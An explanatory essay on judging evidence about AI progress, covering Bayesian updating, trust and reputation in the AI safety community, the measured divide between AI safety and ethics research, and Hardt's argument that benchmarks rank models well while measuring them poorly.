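People also start with different beliefs, so they can remain far apart after seeing a result, even if they agree on how strong the evidence is. In an example with invented numbers, one person gives a 50% chance to the claim that AI will be able to do most AI research within three years, and another gives it 5%. Then a model completes a month-long research project. Both think this had an 80% chance if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it's false, so both multiply their odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The first person now gives the claim an 80% chance, and the second gives it about 17%.

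| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 50% | 5% |
| Odds before | 1 to 1 | 1 to 19 |
| Odds after | 4 to 1 | 4 to 19 |
| Probability after | 80% | 17% |

The first reader now thinks the claim is probably true and the second still thinks it's probably false, but neither has reasoned badly. If both think a missed danger would be nine times as bad as a needless precaution, the result changes only the second reader's decision. The first already wanted precautions, while the second's estimate has risen from below the 10% threshold to above it, so someone can doubt a forecast and still have good reason to act on it.

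More evidence would bring the two readers' estimates closer. After four independent results of the same strength, the second reader would be at 93%. Distrust of the test can prolong disagreement much more than a low starting estimate does. Suppose the second reader also suspects that the company trained its model for the test, and thinks the model had a 60% chance of passing even if the claim is false. Each result then multiplies the odds by only 4/3. The first would raise the 5% to less than 7%, and it would take 16 to exceed 80%.

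The results of METR's 2025 panel of experts and superforecasters fit this account fairly well, because the two groups' estimates moved closer together when they imagined AI succeeding at month-long projects.

Prior beliefs explain the reaction to METR's report on Anthropic less well. Greenblatt had expected a much smaller speed-up, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one, yet both accepted the result. They did have more reason than most people to trust its source.

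### Whom people trust

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how people who worry about catastrophic AI risk share and produce knowledge. They call these people an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and examined its online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group and reads *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about AI risk. The student takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evenings. The student finds friends, career advice and research in the same community.

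In 2022, the year these ideas became widely known, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to them through his FTX Future Fund, which closed when his company went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues say that the community kept gaining influence anyway. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights their finding that members rely heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes requiring researchers to share their materials and disclose how they tested their systems, so outsiders can check the claims.

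This kind of trust helps explain the response to METR's report. A forecaster who has followed METR's work for years has good reason to believe its conclusions even when Anthropic has redacted most of the evidence, while someone who knows METR only from a headline doesn't. Relying on colleagues' reputations is normal in research, and a belief that spreads among friends can still be true. Ahmed and colleagues also studied only one community in depth, so their work can't show that fairness scholars rely on reputation any less.

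Both AI companies and universities face distrust. A policy manager at a nonprofit told Bo and colleagues that AI companies have business reasons to make their models look robust, and that people wrongly assume the companies must know best. A technical researcher said that some people in AI safety are prejudiced against universities because they think much of the good work happened elsewhere. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

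Branford and Kraft say people should be skeptical of claims that AI reasons like a human, because those who profit most from such claims also say they know the research best. They point out that OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath test but had promised only verbally not to train on it. That is a reason to want a written agreement and hidden questions.

Knowing who paid for a piece of work isn't enough to judge it, though. The title page of the 2021 critique of "general" benchmarks by Raji and colleagues lists two of its five authors, Emily Denton and Alex Hanna, as working at Google Research. Wallach works at Microsoft. Few people would dismiss their arguments for that reason. A company's interests can also lead it to overstate or understate its progress. Critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos could do, but METR criticized it for understating how much its research had sped up.

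### How separate the communities are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research. They searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 6,442 papers in the two fields. They sorted the papers by keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety, and mapped who had co-written papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community.

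That figure makes the communities look more separate than they are. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixture of safety and ethics keywords, and the 83.1% seems to leave them out. Roytburg and Miller give separate figures of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. For every collaboration between the two groups, this implies 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. The share within a group is then

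(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

This matches the published figure without counting any mixed authors. But the "mixed" label is broad, because an author needs only one keyword from the other list to get it. A better guide is how often chains of co-authors connect the two groups, which shows a real but moderate divide. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of safety and ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random.

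Roytburg and Miller trace the divide between AI safety and AI ethics to two complaints. Critics of AI safety say that its focus on unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI is harming now. Critics of AI ethics say that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. Both complaints are about priorities, so neither helps determine whether a test score is accurate.

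Money and time also affect which evidence researchers produce. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people work with AI after losing a grant. Lack of time was the biggest obstacle to studying people, followed by lack of funding, and neither obstacle differed significantly between fields. Some researchers who publish benchmarks might therefore prefer to study people if they had the time and money.

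Many people don't fit into one group. In the same survey, 77 of the 93 researchers identified with more than one research area, although technical researchers worked with other disciplines least often. One technical researcher in industry complained about colleagues' "obsession with a single metric" and said such scales had no construct validity, a criticism very close to Raji's.

Raji worked with a researcher from the UK's AI Security Institute on Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks. The team found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, a weakness that worries both fairness scholars and forecasters. They also criticized alignment tests, which often measure qualities such as "harmlessness" that people define differently.

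Safety researchers have supplied some of the skeptics' best evidence. The Center for AI Safety helped create the Remote Labor Index, the set of freelance projects that Marcus expected Mythos to do badly on. METR publishes the weaknesses of its own chart, and Lee reports that its staff urged people on Twitter not to accept the latest results without question. The AI Futures Project offered titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes in its forecast. Newsroom America reports that when METR added tasks that require judgment, Kapoor welcomed the change but said much more work was needed.

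### Hardt's defense of rankings

In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt lists the usual objections to benchmarks, including gaming, bias and the exploitation of data labelers, and writes, "All of this is true." He still thinks benchmarks have driven real progress, because they rank models well even though they measure them badly.

His evidence comes mostly from image recognition. Models ranked in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot, which matched ImageNet's size but used messy web data and was otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the important models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same. The scores didn't carry over, even between similar datasets.

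Hardt is less confident about language models. They train on much of the internet, so a weaker model may rank higher because it saw more material like the test. He compares this to choosing between a better student and one who crammed for the exam. He proposes giving every model the same practice on the task before testing it, though companies would have to allow this for their private models.

Combining many tests into one ranking can also let the addition of weaker models reverse the order of two stronger ones, which Hardt compares to the paradoxes of voting. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests and loses on a third. A's average rank is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A is ahead. Now add two weaker models that come last on the first two tests but finish between B and A on the third. A's average becomes (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B is now ahead even though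 neither model has changed.

Some combined scores, such as the Epoch index, use the size of the scores as well as their order. But that makes the index depend on the scores themselves, the part of a benchmark that Hardt trusts least. His position is a problem both for critics who would abandon benchmarks and for forecasters who fit trend lines to their scores. On his view, benchmarks can be good evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5, but a forecaster needs other evidence to show how much better.
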